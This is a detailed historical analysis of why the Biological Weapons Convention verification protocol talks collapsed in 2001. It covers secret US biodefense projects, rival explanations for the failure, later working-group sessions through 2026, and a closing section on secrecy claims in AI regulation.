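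This support was broad, but some of it was conditional. India wanted limited changes, and Cuba said the text met only some of its concerns. China and Iran had refused in the spring to endorse the text as the basis for negotiation. Press reports had suggested since April that Washington would not back the text, so a government with private doubts could praise it at little risk. On August 3 the South African delegate referred to states that kept "silent reservations". An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol, though it is certain only that no other country said it was withholding support.

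Australia disagreed with the American view of secrecy. Its delegate said the draft would not endanger national security or business information, because countries could manage access to protect both. This is useful evidence because Australia was an American ally that supported export controls, though it had a smaller drug industry and less biodefense research at stake. Japan called the text insufficient but the most realistic option, and considered American participation essential. Iran's delegate complained that an earlier announcement would have saved everyone thousands of days of work.

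Pearson and colleagues urged the other governments to take the text to the UN General Assembly and go ahead without the United States. They expected the protocol to need at least four years to collect the 65 ratifications required to take effect, which would leave time to persuade Washington. A State Department official told *The Washington Post* that going ahead was possible but "not a good idea". Most governments were unwilling even to continue the talks. By Pearson's account, they had not expected so complete a rejection. Their delegates had no instructions on whether a protocol without the United States was better than none, and new instructions were hard to get in August.

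The delegates spent the remaining weeks on a procedural report. They agreed that the 1994 mandate was still in force and that the report should include both the rolling text and the chairman's text, but they could not agree on how to describe what had happened. The Americans said they would block any report that named the United States as the reason for the failure, or even referred to "one delegation". The Western states rejected a suggestion to attach every country's statement instead, because it would set a precedent. The delegates gave up in the early hours of August 18, unable to agree on a one-paragraph report.

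### Powell and Harris

At a press conference on July 29, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion". Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, disagreed in *Bioweapons treaty*, published in the Christian Science Monitor on August 24. She wrote that the Clinton administration "would have embraced the protocol" and worked with the Europeans to finish it. Clinton officials had agreed that the BWC was unverifiable in the strict sense, and they shared the Bush administration's worries about trade secrets and biodefense. But their goal was to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and Harris thought the draft did this with protections that in some cases exceeded those of the chemical treaty.

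Tóth issued his text two months after Clinton left office, so his administration never had to decide on it. Harris had also worked for the side of a divided government that wanted the more intrusive protocol. In 1998 the White House had ruled out random visits, which the final draft contained. Alan Zelicoff, the Sandia physicist, had told the House subcommittee in June that a few junior council staff had suppressed the results of mock inspections. Mahley did not endorse the charge, but blamed inattention by senior officials, which had left the policy "to mire at relatively junior levels".

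Powell's claim fits what the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had been saying for years, but it fits the Clinton White House's position less well. In 2000 the United States had joined other NATO and G8 governments in calling for the negotiations to be completed soon, and the Pentagon had proposed rules for up to 20 visits per country without an accusation of a violation. An administration like Clinton's would probably have kept bargaining over the number of visits, the declaration forms and the review of exports rather than reject the whole approach. To ratify a protocol, it would also have needed two thirds of the Senate, which had voted down the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

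## Secret biodefense projects come to light, September to December 2001

On September 4, 2001, six weeks after Mahley rejected the protocol in Geneva, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly copied several steps a country would take to build a biological arsenal. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described three projects, which officials said were meant to improve American defenses. It also reported, citing unnamed administration officials, that the need to keep such work secret was "a significant reason" for President Bush's decision to reject the protocol. The Pentagon denied this the same day.

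### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 after receiving reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs made to spread microbes. Its officers tried to get one and failed, so the agency built a model and tested it at Battelle, a military contractor in Ohio. The tests used simulants, harmless substances that behave like weapons agents. The model lacked a fuse and other parts, and intelligence officials stressed that nobody could have used it as a weapon. The tests ended in mid-2000. By then the project had become controversial among the officials who knew of it, and the CIA did not ask for more money, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

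The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, ran Bacchus. Its experts assembled a small germ factory at a former nuclear test site in Nevada, using only equipment bought commercially in the United States and Europe, and ran it with a simulant. They hoped the purchases would form a pattern that could reveal a real weapons program, but they found no such pattern. The project cost $1.6 million and ended before President Clinton left office.

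When Edward Lacey told Congress in July 2001 that a weapons plant could fit in an ordinary building, the Pentagon already had supporting evidence from its secret Bacchus experiment. But Bacchus tested whether outsiders would notice somebody building a plant, not whether inspectors inside it would recognize its purpose, which is what the practice inspections were meant to test.

Jefferson was a broader program of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had studied biological and chemical threats since 1997. The program's existence was public, but many of its details were classified. In 1997 Russian scientists had published an account of a genetically modified anthrax strain that resisted Russia's own vaccine. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the strain would also defeat the vaccine it was giving American soldiers, so the United States asked Russia for a sample, which Russia promised but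 did not deliver. The CIA drew up plans to reproduce the strain, then hesitated because it had no report of an adversary turning it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan in early 2001. Work on the strain had not started by September 4, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld confirmed that the administration meant to go ahead, as Watson (2001) reported in *Secret US germ tests threat to treaty*. The Pentagon approved the plan in October.

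### Whether the model bomb broke the treaty

The first part of the BWC's Article I allows microbes and toxins that serve a protective or other peaceful purpose, but the second part, which bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile purposes, contains no such exception.

The anthrax plan came under the first part, and most American critics of the secrecy accepted that the plan was legal. Elisa Harris, a former National Security Council official, wrote in *Research Not to be Hidden* that it did not violate the treaty but raised legitimate concerns. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reported that a Russian official, Alexander Gorbovsky, said developing a new anthrax strain would be a violation. That position was awkward for Moscow because Russian scientists had made the strain first.

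Clear Vision was harder to defend. CIA lawyers decided that the treaty permitted it because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun, and some of Clinton's aides worried that the benefits did not justify the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which agreed with the CIA. When officials debated the question again after the tests, they could not reach a consensus. One official said at the time, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," and a State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

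The two sides disagreed about what makes a device "designed" for hostile purposes. For the CIA, it depended on what the builder meant to do with the device. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, argued in *Defending Against Biodefence* (2003) that it depends on the device itself, so a bomb has a hostile design even if its owner only wants to study it.

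Rosenberg's reading fits the text better, because the drafters wrote an exception for protective purposes into the first part of the article and left it out of the second. That reading also had some official support. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, told a Senate committee that creating a weapon would mean working on dissemination and delivery systems, and that such work was "clearly prohibited". The CIA's strongest point was that its model could not function as a weapon. But any country could make the CIA's broader argument from intent, and American officials had been saying for years that outsiders cannot verify intent.

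James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, told the *Times* that the research, as the reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such work could be justified in some cases, but that the government should do it openly. He said that when a secret program comes out, other countries ignore fine legal distinctions and assume the worst. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's interpretation of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

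### What the United States had left out of its declarations

Whatever their legal status, the secret projects and the Nevada site never appeared in the biodefense reports that BWC members had agreed to exchange every year, according to Zanders and colleagues. The United States normally reported more than most countries. For 1998 it listed 18 facilities and 1,063 people, some of them part-time. There was nothing to report about the anthrax plan, because the Pentagon had not yet approved it.

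*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a study of American and Soviet programs, found that the United States reported only some of the Defense Department's projects and none from the CIA or the Department of Energy. The government may have been relying on the wording of the form, which asked only about facilities that devoted "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national biodefense program. Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute, told The American Prospect (*Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"*) that the research would have been permissible if the government had done it openly and reported it.

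The annual reports were voluntary in practice, so omissions had few consequences, but declarations under the protocol would have been mandatory. If the protocol had taken effect in about 2005, roughly the earliest date its supporters expected, the ten-year history in the first American declaration would have reached back to 1995 and covered both Clear Vision and Bacchus, at least in summary. The draft would also have required countries to declare large chambers for testing aerosols. The same study identified three such chambers, in Maryland and Nevada, that the United States had not reported, and the two in Maryland were far above the size at which the draft required a declaration. The United States would have had to disclose this work or knowingly break a binding agreement.

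Visits posed less of a threat than declarations. The *Times* expected the draft to open Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, to inspection, but the United States already declared that site. The host would also have decided what visitors saw on a transparency visit, and could have kept them away from a model bomb. Mahley had said in July that the main danger to biodefense came from the declarations.

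### The evidence that secrecy drove the decision

At the Pentagon's briefing on September 4, a reporter asked the spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, whether the wish to keep these programs confidential was related "in any way" to the rejection of the protocol. "Absolutely not," she answered, but she then listed the administration's concerns, including the information the protocol would reveal about American biodefense. Asked again, she said the protocol's foremost problem was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense" (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). Her answers are consistent only if she meant that the administration rejected the protocol partly to protect biodefense secrets in general, but not to hide these particular projects.

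Clarke also said she did not think the published details had harmed the program. If she was right, the government could probably have acknowledged the projects years earlier without helping an enemy, though it might still have had good reasons to withhold the results.

Rosenberg went much further than the *Times*, writing in January 2003 that the insistence on "threat assessment", the government's term for studying weapons to defend against them, had "killed compliance monitoring". She thought it had killed both the strong measures that governments first proposed and the weak final draft.

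Her best evidence is Mahley's testimony to Congress two weeks before he rejected the protocol. By her account, he admitted under questioning that several agencies did biological work whose purpose could look ambiguous, and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures to protect their interests. This public statement by the chief negotiator supports the view that the agencies feared what visitors might conclude about the work's purpose, as well as what they might learn.

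The rest of her case is weaker. She wrote that Mahley "reportedly" agreed to the rejection after seeing what Battelle was doing under Project Jefferson, but did not say who had reported it. An unnamed "knowledgeable source" told her that the three projects had predecessors, including a Pentagon program in the late 1990s that made hundreds of small bombs. She also wrote that officials had known about the *Times* article since May. If so, rejecting the protocol in July could not have kept these three projects secret for long. It could, however, have protected other projects, or the expansion the Bush administration was planning.

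The timing is another problem for Rosenberg's account. The Departments of Defense and Energy were already resisting random visits in the mid-1990s, before the CIA began Clear Vision, and the White House ruled them out in January 1998. Even after the projects began, few senior officials knew about them. Clinton was never briefed, according to the *Times*, and the Pentagon did not tell the White House about its germ factory. Officials who had not heard of the projects could not have been trying to protect them, but the agencies that ran them did know, and they could press their objections without explaining them to everyone else.

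Alan Zelicoff, the Sandia scientist who had called the protocol's measures "worse than worthless", rejected a stronger version of the charge. Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando had suggested that Washington turned down the protocol mainly to hide illegal research. Government Executive's *Scientist defends federal bioweapons research* pointed out that they offered no new evidence. Zelicoff said he was "insulted". He regularly read classified documents on American biodefense and had never suspected that anybody intended to develop weapons for the battlefield. He had also asked colleagues in the intelligence agencies directly whether their agencies had violated the BWC, and they said no.

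His testimony is good evidence against a secret offensive program, and even Rosenberg did not believe the United States intended to have offensive weapons. It does not rebut the narrower claim that officials wanted to hide defensive work. Zelicoff partly confirmed that claim when he said the administration had rejected the protocol because the risk of losing national security and business information far outweighed its benefits. His assurance that "it's not possible to keep that kind of a secret" was also less convincing because the Pentagon had kept Bacchus from the White House.

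Unlike the officials in the *Times*, Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, spoke on the record. In November 2002 he said officials had worried that the protocol would make the United States declare agents it had created for defensive research, and that declaring them could help its enemies. He added that defensive work could closely resemble offensive work, and that international investigators might misread it.

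A government might hide biodefense work to keep an enemy from learning which attacks it cannot stop, and officials openly gave this reason before and after the disclosure. It might also want to keep other members of the treaty from asking whether the work was legal. The second motive is plausible because the United States had built something that its own officials could not agree was lawful, had not declared it, and would probably have had to declare it under the protocol. That this concern influenced the decision in 2001 remains an inference. The direct evidence is the unnamed officials' statement to the *Times*, which does not separate the two motives or show how much secrecy mattered compared with export controls and doubts about verification. Zanders and colleagues call American unwillingness to open the projects to scrutiny "an additional reason" for the rejection, which seems about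 right, though they cite no separate evidence for it.

None of these projects depended on a drug company's trade secrets. Even if negotiators had exempted the whole drug industry from visits, the agencies would still have objected.

### The anthrax letters

The foreign reaction was mild. European governments, which had supported the protocol, said nothing in public about the projects. One European official did tell Brugger that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that suspicious work was legitimate biodefense. A week after the article appeared, terrorists attacked New York and Washington. Rosenberg wrote that allied officials had privately said they were angry and would have protested openly if not for their sympathy for the United States.

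Within a month of the attacks, somebody began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Five people died. The letters strengthened the administration's argument for more biodefense, but they also drew attention to what American laboratories were already doing. In December the Army confirmed that its scientists at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had made small quantities of dried anthrax since the early 1990s to test detectors and decontamination methods. Rosenberg wrote that the government had not declared this work either. Investigators had not identified the sender by January 2002.

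### The review conference

The BWC's fifth review conference opened in Geneva on November 19, with Tibor Tóth presiding. In the American speech, John Bolton accused Iraq and North Korea of violating the treaty and said Iran probably had too. He also named Libya, Syria and Sudan. USINFO's *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (2001) has the full text. Bolton attacked the protocol because it would not have stopped cheats. He did not mention trade secrets or the exposure of American biodefense, both central to the American case against it in July. He said biodefense efforts would increase after the anthrax attacks but did not mention the three projects.

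In its reply, Iran accused the United States of duplicity over arms control and cited the secret biodefense programs, much as the European official had feared.

Bolton proposed that countries pass criminal laws against biological weapons work, tighten security for dangerous microbes, and resolve doubts about compliance by mutual consent, which could include voluntary visits. He also supported international investigations of suspicious outbreaks. During the conference the Americans tried to give the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, the power to start such investigations, and they opposed extending them to facilities, as the European Union wanted. Zanders and colleagues noted that the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from a military laboratory, so an investigation that excluded facilities could have missed the cause. The American version would also have kept foreign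 inspectors out of places like Battelle unless the United States invited them.

Delegates had nevertheless agreed on much of a final declaration by the last day, December 7. Less than two hours before the scheduled end, the United States proposed annual meetings of the treaty's members, on condition that the conference end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Experts could meet under the new arrangement but not negotiate. *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) describes shock and anger, above all among the European allies, who had received no warning and refused to attend a meeting of the Western group. Diplomats had heard unconfirmed rumors that the Pentagon was behind the condition.

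Bolton told reporters that the last day is "when you negotiate", and that Washington had signaled its position for weeks. According to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, a State Department official said the conference was already in trouble over the American accusations of cheating and over trade in biological goods, and that the Europeans had used the proposal as an excuse to blame the United States. Those disputes were unresolved, but Rissanen reported progress on the accusations that same day, and Tóth thought the declaration was 95 percent ready. The proposal seems to have ended whatever chance of agreement remained. The delegates suspended the conference until November 11, 2002, leaving the Ad Hoc Group's mandate formally in force.

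## Explanations and further tests since 2001

When the treaty's members resumed their suspended review conference in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings on a fixed list of topics that did not include a protocol. Former negotiators and outside experts were already arguing about why the talks had failed. They variously blamed drug companies, secret biodefense work, biology itself, the Bush administration's dislike of treaties, the 1994 mandate and other governments' demands. Most of these played some part, and evidence published since 2001 gives a better idea of how much each mattered.

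### Explanations that start in Washington

The drug industry group PhRMA had opposed random visits since 1996, and the White House ruled them out in 1998, so the industry is an obvious possible cause of the protocol's collapse. But the industry later lost this argument inside the government, according to Kenneth Ward, the deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001. Ward wrote in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States eventually supported random visits to declared sites, along with declarations by large producers of biological products. It wanted the visits to add transparency, not to confirm that declarations were accurate.

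This probably explains why, at the September 2000 hearing, the Pentagon proposed visits while the Commerce Department said the government rejected routine ones. Commerce may still have been describing the older policy. PhRMA had not changed its position, so the Clinton administration had overruled the group on the point it cared about most. The industry may have had more influence under President Bush, but the published record does not show that it did.

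There is better evidence for biodefense secrecy, which several officials, one of them on the record, gave as a reason for the rejection. Ward's explanation of the failure mentions neither American biodefense nor trade secrets, but that is only weak evidence against either one. He left the delegation before Tibor Tóth issued the chairman's text, and because he was defending his government's record, he had little reason to raise a motive that made it look bad.

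The doubt that inspectors could verify the BWC is older than both PhRMA's campaign and the secret projects. According to Ward, the first Bush administration blocked negotiations at the 1991 review conference because it thought no international system could verify compliance. It agreed only to the VEREX study. This was five years before PhRMA took a position and six before the CIA began building its model germ bomb. The argument was convenient for drug companies and the secret projects in 2001, but American officials did not invent it then to protect them.

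Ward's technical case rests partly on how quickly a government could produce an agent. A government no longer needs a stockpile, because once it had decided to attack, it could take over a legitimate drug plant and grow starter cultures into large quantities of an agent within days. Until then, inspectors would find nothing illegal at the plant. This is a serious problem for routine visits that longer visits or bigger teams would not solve. But the government would still have to choose and test an agent, work out how to spread it and build the bombs or sprayers. Iraq and the Soviet Union both left evidence when they did this kind of work.

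Other critics blamed the Bush administration's general hostility to treaties. It abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in March 2001, and in December it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ward thought that the charge of unilateralism gave other governments a convenient scapegoat. Still, unilateralism helps to explain the administration's manner. Donald Mahley rejected the text "even with changes", and John Bolton tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate on the last day of the review conference.

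In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that the Obama administration would not revive the protocol negotiations because it did not believe a binding protocol could achieve meaningful verification. Obama was much friendlier to arms control than Bush, so hostility to treaties cannot be the only reason the United States opposed a protocol. But leaving old talks alone is easier than rejecting a nearly finished text, so the 2009 decision does not show that a Democratic president would have rejected the protocol in 2001.

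### A mandate with something for everyone

Ward argued that two of the four parts of the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate doomed the talks. The Western states wanted the first part, measures to promote compliance, and nobody objected to the second, improving the voluntary exchange of information. Russia demanded the third, on definitions and "objective criteria", as a condition for negotiating. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mainly of developing countries, insisted on the fourth, on trade and technical cooperation. Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, supporters of the last two parts could block progress on the first.

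Russia used its role in the negotiations to try to rewrite the ban. In 1995 it proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". An angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty simply because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set threshold quantities of pathogens and toxins, below which a site would have counted as compliant. Since a few kilograms can make a weapon, this could have legalized part of a weapons program.

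Russia at first wanted only the UN Security Council to be able to authorize challenge investigations, which would have given Moscow a veto. It later proposed barring evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet program. Ward inferred that Russia was protecting illegal work. That seems likely, given the Soviet record and Russia's refusal to open its military sites, but the proposals alone do not prove it.

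The Non-Aligned states' demands on export controls were more specific than their public speeches suggested. Iran, India, Pakistan and China were the main drafters of a scheme under which a government would have to license an export if the buyer's government promised to use it peacefully. If the exporter refused, the buyer could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would bind everyone. The scheme would also have abolished the Australia Group. To defend a refusal, the exporter would have had to show that the buyer was breaking the BWC, which in practice meant revealing secret intelligence and how it was obtained. The export dispute was therefore also partly about secrets, though drug companies and biodefense laboratories had no stake in those secrets.

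In 1999 the Non-Aligned states also proposed cutting the number of random visits whenever requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the planned number, which might have left no random visits in a busy year. Tóth's text instead reserved at least 60 visits a year for transparency.

Ward thought the talks had already reached an impasse by May 2001, two months before Mahley's speech. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Iran said there would be no protocol without a solution on exports. Pakistan demanded the right to refuse a challenge investigation on national security grounds, so the United States was not alone in trying to keep inspectors away from its secrets. On May 4 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called on the Ad Hoc Group to return to the bracketed rolling text. Ward concluded that the chairman's text was "dead-on-arrival",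 and that the Western states would have had to accept a harmful protocol or walk away.

In July, however, China, Iran and Russia all favored finishing the protocol on the basis of that same text, which is a problem for Ward's argument. They risked little by praising the text then or by complaining about it in May. Ward himself noted that China and the more radical Non-Aligned states had challenged the chairman's drafts of the chemical treaty and the nuclear test ban, and had won more concessions in the final negotiations on both. Chairman's drafts still became the basis of both treaties. Ward considered the dissatisfaction in 2001 much wider and deeper, and he may be right, but this was never tested. Because the United States rejected the protocol, these governments never had to say what terms they would accept.

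### Removing one obstacle at a time

One way to compare the explanations is to imagine July 2001 with one obstacle removed and everything else unchanged. This is guesswork, but the participants said enough about their reasons to make some guesses much better than others.

If PhRMA had endorsed the chairman's text, the protocol would have had a better chance in the Senate, and Mahley would have lost one of his six main objections. Washington would almost certainly still have rejected it, because the Pentagon would have worried about its laboratories and the State Department's verification officials would have thought the draft was useless. The industry does not seem to have caused the earlier delays either, since PhRMA urged the White House in 1997 to adopt a negotiating position.

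Removing the biodefense problem would have made a bigger difference, but probably not in July 2001. If Tóth had rewritten the forms so that nobody could work out which agents the United States was preparing for, Mahley would have lost the objection he stated most strongly. He could still have claimed that the draft had no benefits and refused to trade away export controls. The change might have mattered years earlier, because the Departments of Defense and Energy would have had less reason to resist visits in the mid-1990s. The American delegation might then have had instructions before 1998, and Tóth might have produced his text while Clinton was still in office. The agencies argued mostly in private, so we don't know how much less they would have resisted.

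The protocol would have had its best chance if American officials had believed that inspections worked. A real benefit would have answered Mahley's objection about business secrets, and the administration would then have had to bargain over biodefense and exports instead of dismissing the whole approach. It might still have failed to reach an agreement. The doubt about inspections is also hard to separate from secrecy, because some of the agencies that judged the evidence had secrets to protect from inspectors. Their doubt could have been sincere and still have lasted partly because nobody in those agencies wanted to test it.

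A different president would probably have kept negotiating, as Elisa Harris argued. Ward's report that Clinton's officials had accepted random visits supports her view. That president would then have faced the demands Ward described, and later a doubtful Senate. The most likely outcome was another year or two of talks, perhaps ending in a protocol that the United States signed but did not ratify.

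If the other governments had dropped their demands on exports, the Bush administration would still have rejected the protocol, because it had many other reasons. Under a president who wanted a protocol, the same concession could have been decisive. The flawed 1994 mandate would have been the hardest obstacle to avoid. Ward admitted that the Western states could get a consensus only by including everyone's aims, so without a flawed mandate there would probably have been no negotiation.

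These guesses all rely on a record with a large gap, because the Bush administration classified its review. If most of the problems Mahley left out of his speech concerned biodefense, the secrecy explanation would be stronger than it looks now.

### The 2004 plan for trial inspections

If the doubt about inspections mattered most, practice inspections were the obvious way to test it. Congress had asked for them in 1999, but the executive branch still had not carried out the full assessment the law required. In 2004 Amy Smithson, who had run the *House of Cards* study at the Stimson Center, brought together 14 experts from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan trials at American companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published their plan that November as *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban*.

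The group included current or former employees of Monsanto, Merck, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline. Frank Malinoski had inspected biological weapons sites in the Soviet Union and Iraq, and George Robertson had done so in Iraq. Will Carpenter had represented the chemical industry during the trial inspections that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Staff from the chemical industry's association attended the first meeting, in March, to describe what chemical companies had learned from those trials, and the experts met again in June. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, paid for the project.

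The experts wanted to start with a simple trial and move on to harder ones. Each would begin well before anyone entered a plant, with a detailed briefing for companies that might volunteer on what a host had to do. The inspectors would then hold a tabletop exercise, using only public information about the site, to decide what to look for and who should be on the team. The delegation would include government escorts, an ombudsman and an observer from the chemical industry.

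The inspectors would spend five days on site and do four things:

- They would tour the plant, examine its collection of microbial strains and take a sample of a finished product.
- They would review records chosen because they overlapped, so that a false entry in one would conflict with another.
- They would interview staff, both in meetings and on the production line.
- They would cross-check important facts, and ask whether the plant made sense operationally, scientifically and financially.

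The British did something close to this in their practice inspections. The inspectors checked throughout for departures from normal scientific and industrial practice, which people who had run such plants could judge better than diplomats.

Two rules protected the host's secrets. A company could black out confidential data unrelated to BWC compliance, and inspectors would automatically sample only a final product, which a competitor could usually buy anyway. The experts considered sampling the best way, apart from reading documents, to find a "smoking gun" in a real inspection, and they drafted procedures for taking samples during production. They planned to refine these procedures in the trials until both companies and inspectors were satisfied.

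The rule on documents would have been the harder one to apply, because some records, such as a vaccine plant's purchases of growth medium, are both commercial secrets and evidence about compliance. The trials might have shown how often this conflict arises but, like the British inspections, they would have shown less about whether inspectors could catch violators.

The plan was more intrusive than the chairman's text, whose transparency visits were shorter and involved no sampling. The industry veterans would also have shown inspectors the strain collection, which holds a biotechnology company's most valuable property. They did not speak for their employers, and several had retired, so they had less to lose than a chief executive would, but they knew what there was to steal. Their willingness to go further than the diplomats is good evidence that the commercial problem was manageable, or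 at least that people who understood it thought so.

The experts wrote that the usual claims about inspections, that they could not work and would automatically expose secrets, "hang in the air unchallenged". No account of a trial under the plan seems to have been published. A trial needed a company to volunteer and a government that wanted the results, and CSIS noted that nobody was trying to restart the protocol talks.

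### A new working group

Verification stayed off the treaty's formal agenda for about twenty years. It came back partly because in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work. Russia never proved the charge, but the dispute showed other governments again that the treaty had no good way to settle one. At the end of that year the ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, quoted in Arms Control Today (2024), was to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures". The 1994 mandate had also used the word "possible" so that governments could vote for the same sentence whether or not they wanted verification.

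The group's job is broader but less ambitious than the Ad Hoc Group's. It covers seven topics, including scientific developments, national laws and help for countries that suffer an attack, as well as compliance and verification. It is supposed to recommend measures to the next review conference, in 2027, and has not tried to draft a protocol. Like its predecessor, it works by consensus. A session in December 2024 ended in failure, and the seventh session closed on December 12, 2025, without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Three days later, the annual meeting of the treaty's members could not start its work because Russia blocked the agenda.

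### The AI verification proposal

Between those two failures, on September 23, 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the effort to risky laboratory research, which he blamed for the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States had kept its distance from verification since 2001. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reports that the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested writing it into international agreements.

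Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and no plan followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the wait for a plan, as seen by an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings. The White House and the State Department published no explanation, and the United States submitted no paper to the December session of the working group. On December 15 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime side event in Geneva with officials from three other departments. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification itself in his last paragraph. The speakers avoided a question about how to make such a system reliable enough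 to trust.

Lucas Fluegel (2025) wrote *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* for the Carnegie Endowment a few days before the Geneva meetings. He urged governments to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content, and argued that the president might back the treaty if it became a way to export American AI. He also reported that some BWC experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual use. By his account, nobody in the field expected AI alone to close the verification gap.

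In principle, an AI system could avoid much of the dispute over secrecy. Software that reads scientific papers, customs data and governments' own reports does not need to enter a vaccine plant, so it cannot see the layout or take a sample. But illegal work may leave no clear sign outside the building, a weakness VEREX found in off-site measures in 1993. The purchases for the Pentagon's Bacchus project also left no telltale pattern. Current AI might find patterns that analysts in 2000 could not, but the United States has not published any test of this.

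Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, described the February and August 2026 sessions day by day and recorded no American proposal for an AI system at either. When the August session opened, delegates had submitted only one working paper, from Iran, on attacks against peaceful biological facilities.

### What blocks agreement now

The talks have gone better than the AI proposal. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie described a clear consensus in February that the 2027 review conference should create a further working group on compliance and verification, but members disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many others objected, and some wanted verification to cover the promise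 of trade and cooperation as well. Governments also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding, and some argued that no effective system had ever been voluntary.

*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of August, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the working group's report. They had settled nearly all the text on what the new group would discuss, although the United States had again questioned the words "legally binding". Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions. None of the agreed text counts until members accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

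Export controls are still among the hardest subjects. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused license, and exporters want to keep sole control of the decision, as they did in 1994. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, also calls this dispute deeply contested. The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the session by video that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance.

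This gives some support to Ward, because the disputes he blamed for the failure in 2001, over export controls and Russian and Iranian objections under a consensus rule, can still hold up a much milder package with no inspections. Guthrie does not report trade secrets or American biodefense as sticking points in the 2026 sessions. The nearest thing to a dispute over biodefense secrets is a Russian proposal to add military laboratories abroad to the annual information exchange, which would presumably affect the United States more than most countries.

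The old conflict has probably not gone away. Governments in the working group are still negotiating over whether to hold talks about verification, and nobody has proposed sending inspectors to a particular kind of plant, so drug companies have had nothing to oppose and the Pentagon has had no declaration forms to worry about. If the 2027 conference creates the new group, its members will have to decide who may enter a vaccine factory and what they may see there. They will probably have to do so without the evidence that Congress asked for in 1999, because it seems that no official trial has taken place at an American drug company.

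## How secrecy claims have shaped AI rules, 2024 to 2026

No government has yet had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into an AI company. But since 2024 legislators in Europe and California have decided what AI companies must disclose and to whom. Companies have raised much the same secrecy objection that PhRMA raised in the 1990s, and one has taken it to court. So far secrecy claims have narrowed these rules more often than they have defeated them, and governments have given themselves broader exemptions than they have given companies.

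### What AI companies guard

An AI company's nearest equivalent to a drug company's engineered microbe is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them gets the whole model without paying to train it, and can remove the safeguards that stop it from answering dangerous questions. But Mistral, Meta and several Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their models for anyone to download.

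Training methods are harder to protect, because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. A developer first trains a general model on huge amounts of text and other material, then adjusts it with smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Rivals know this outline, but not the details that make one company's model better than another's.

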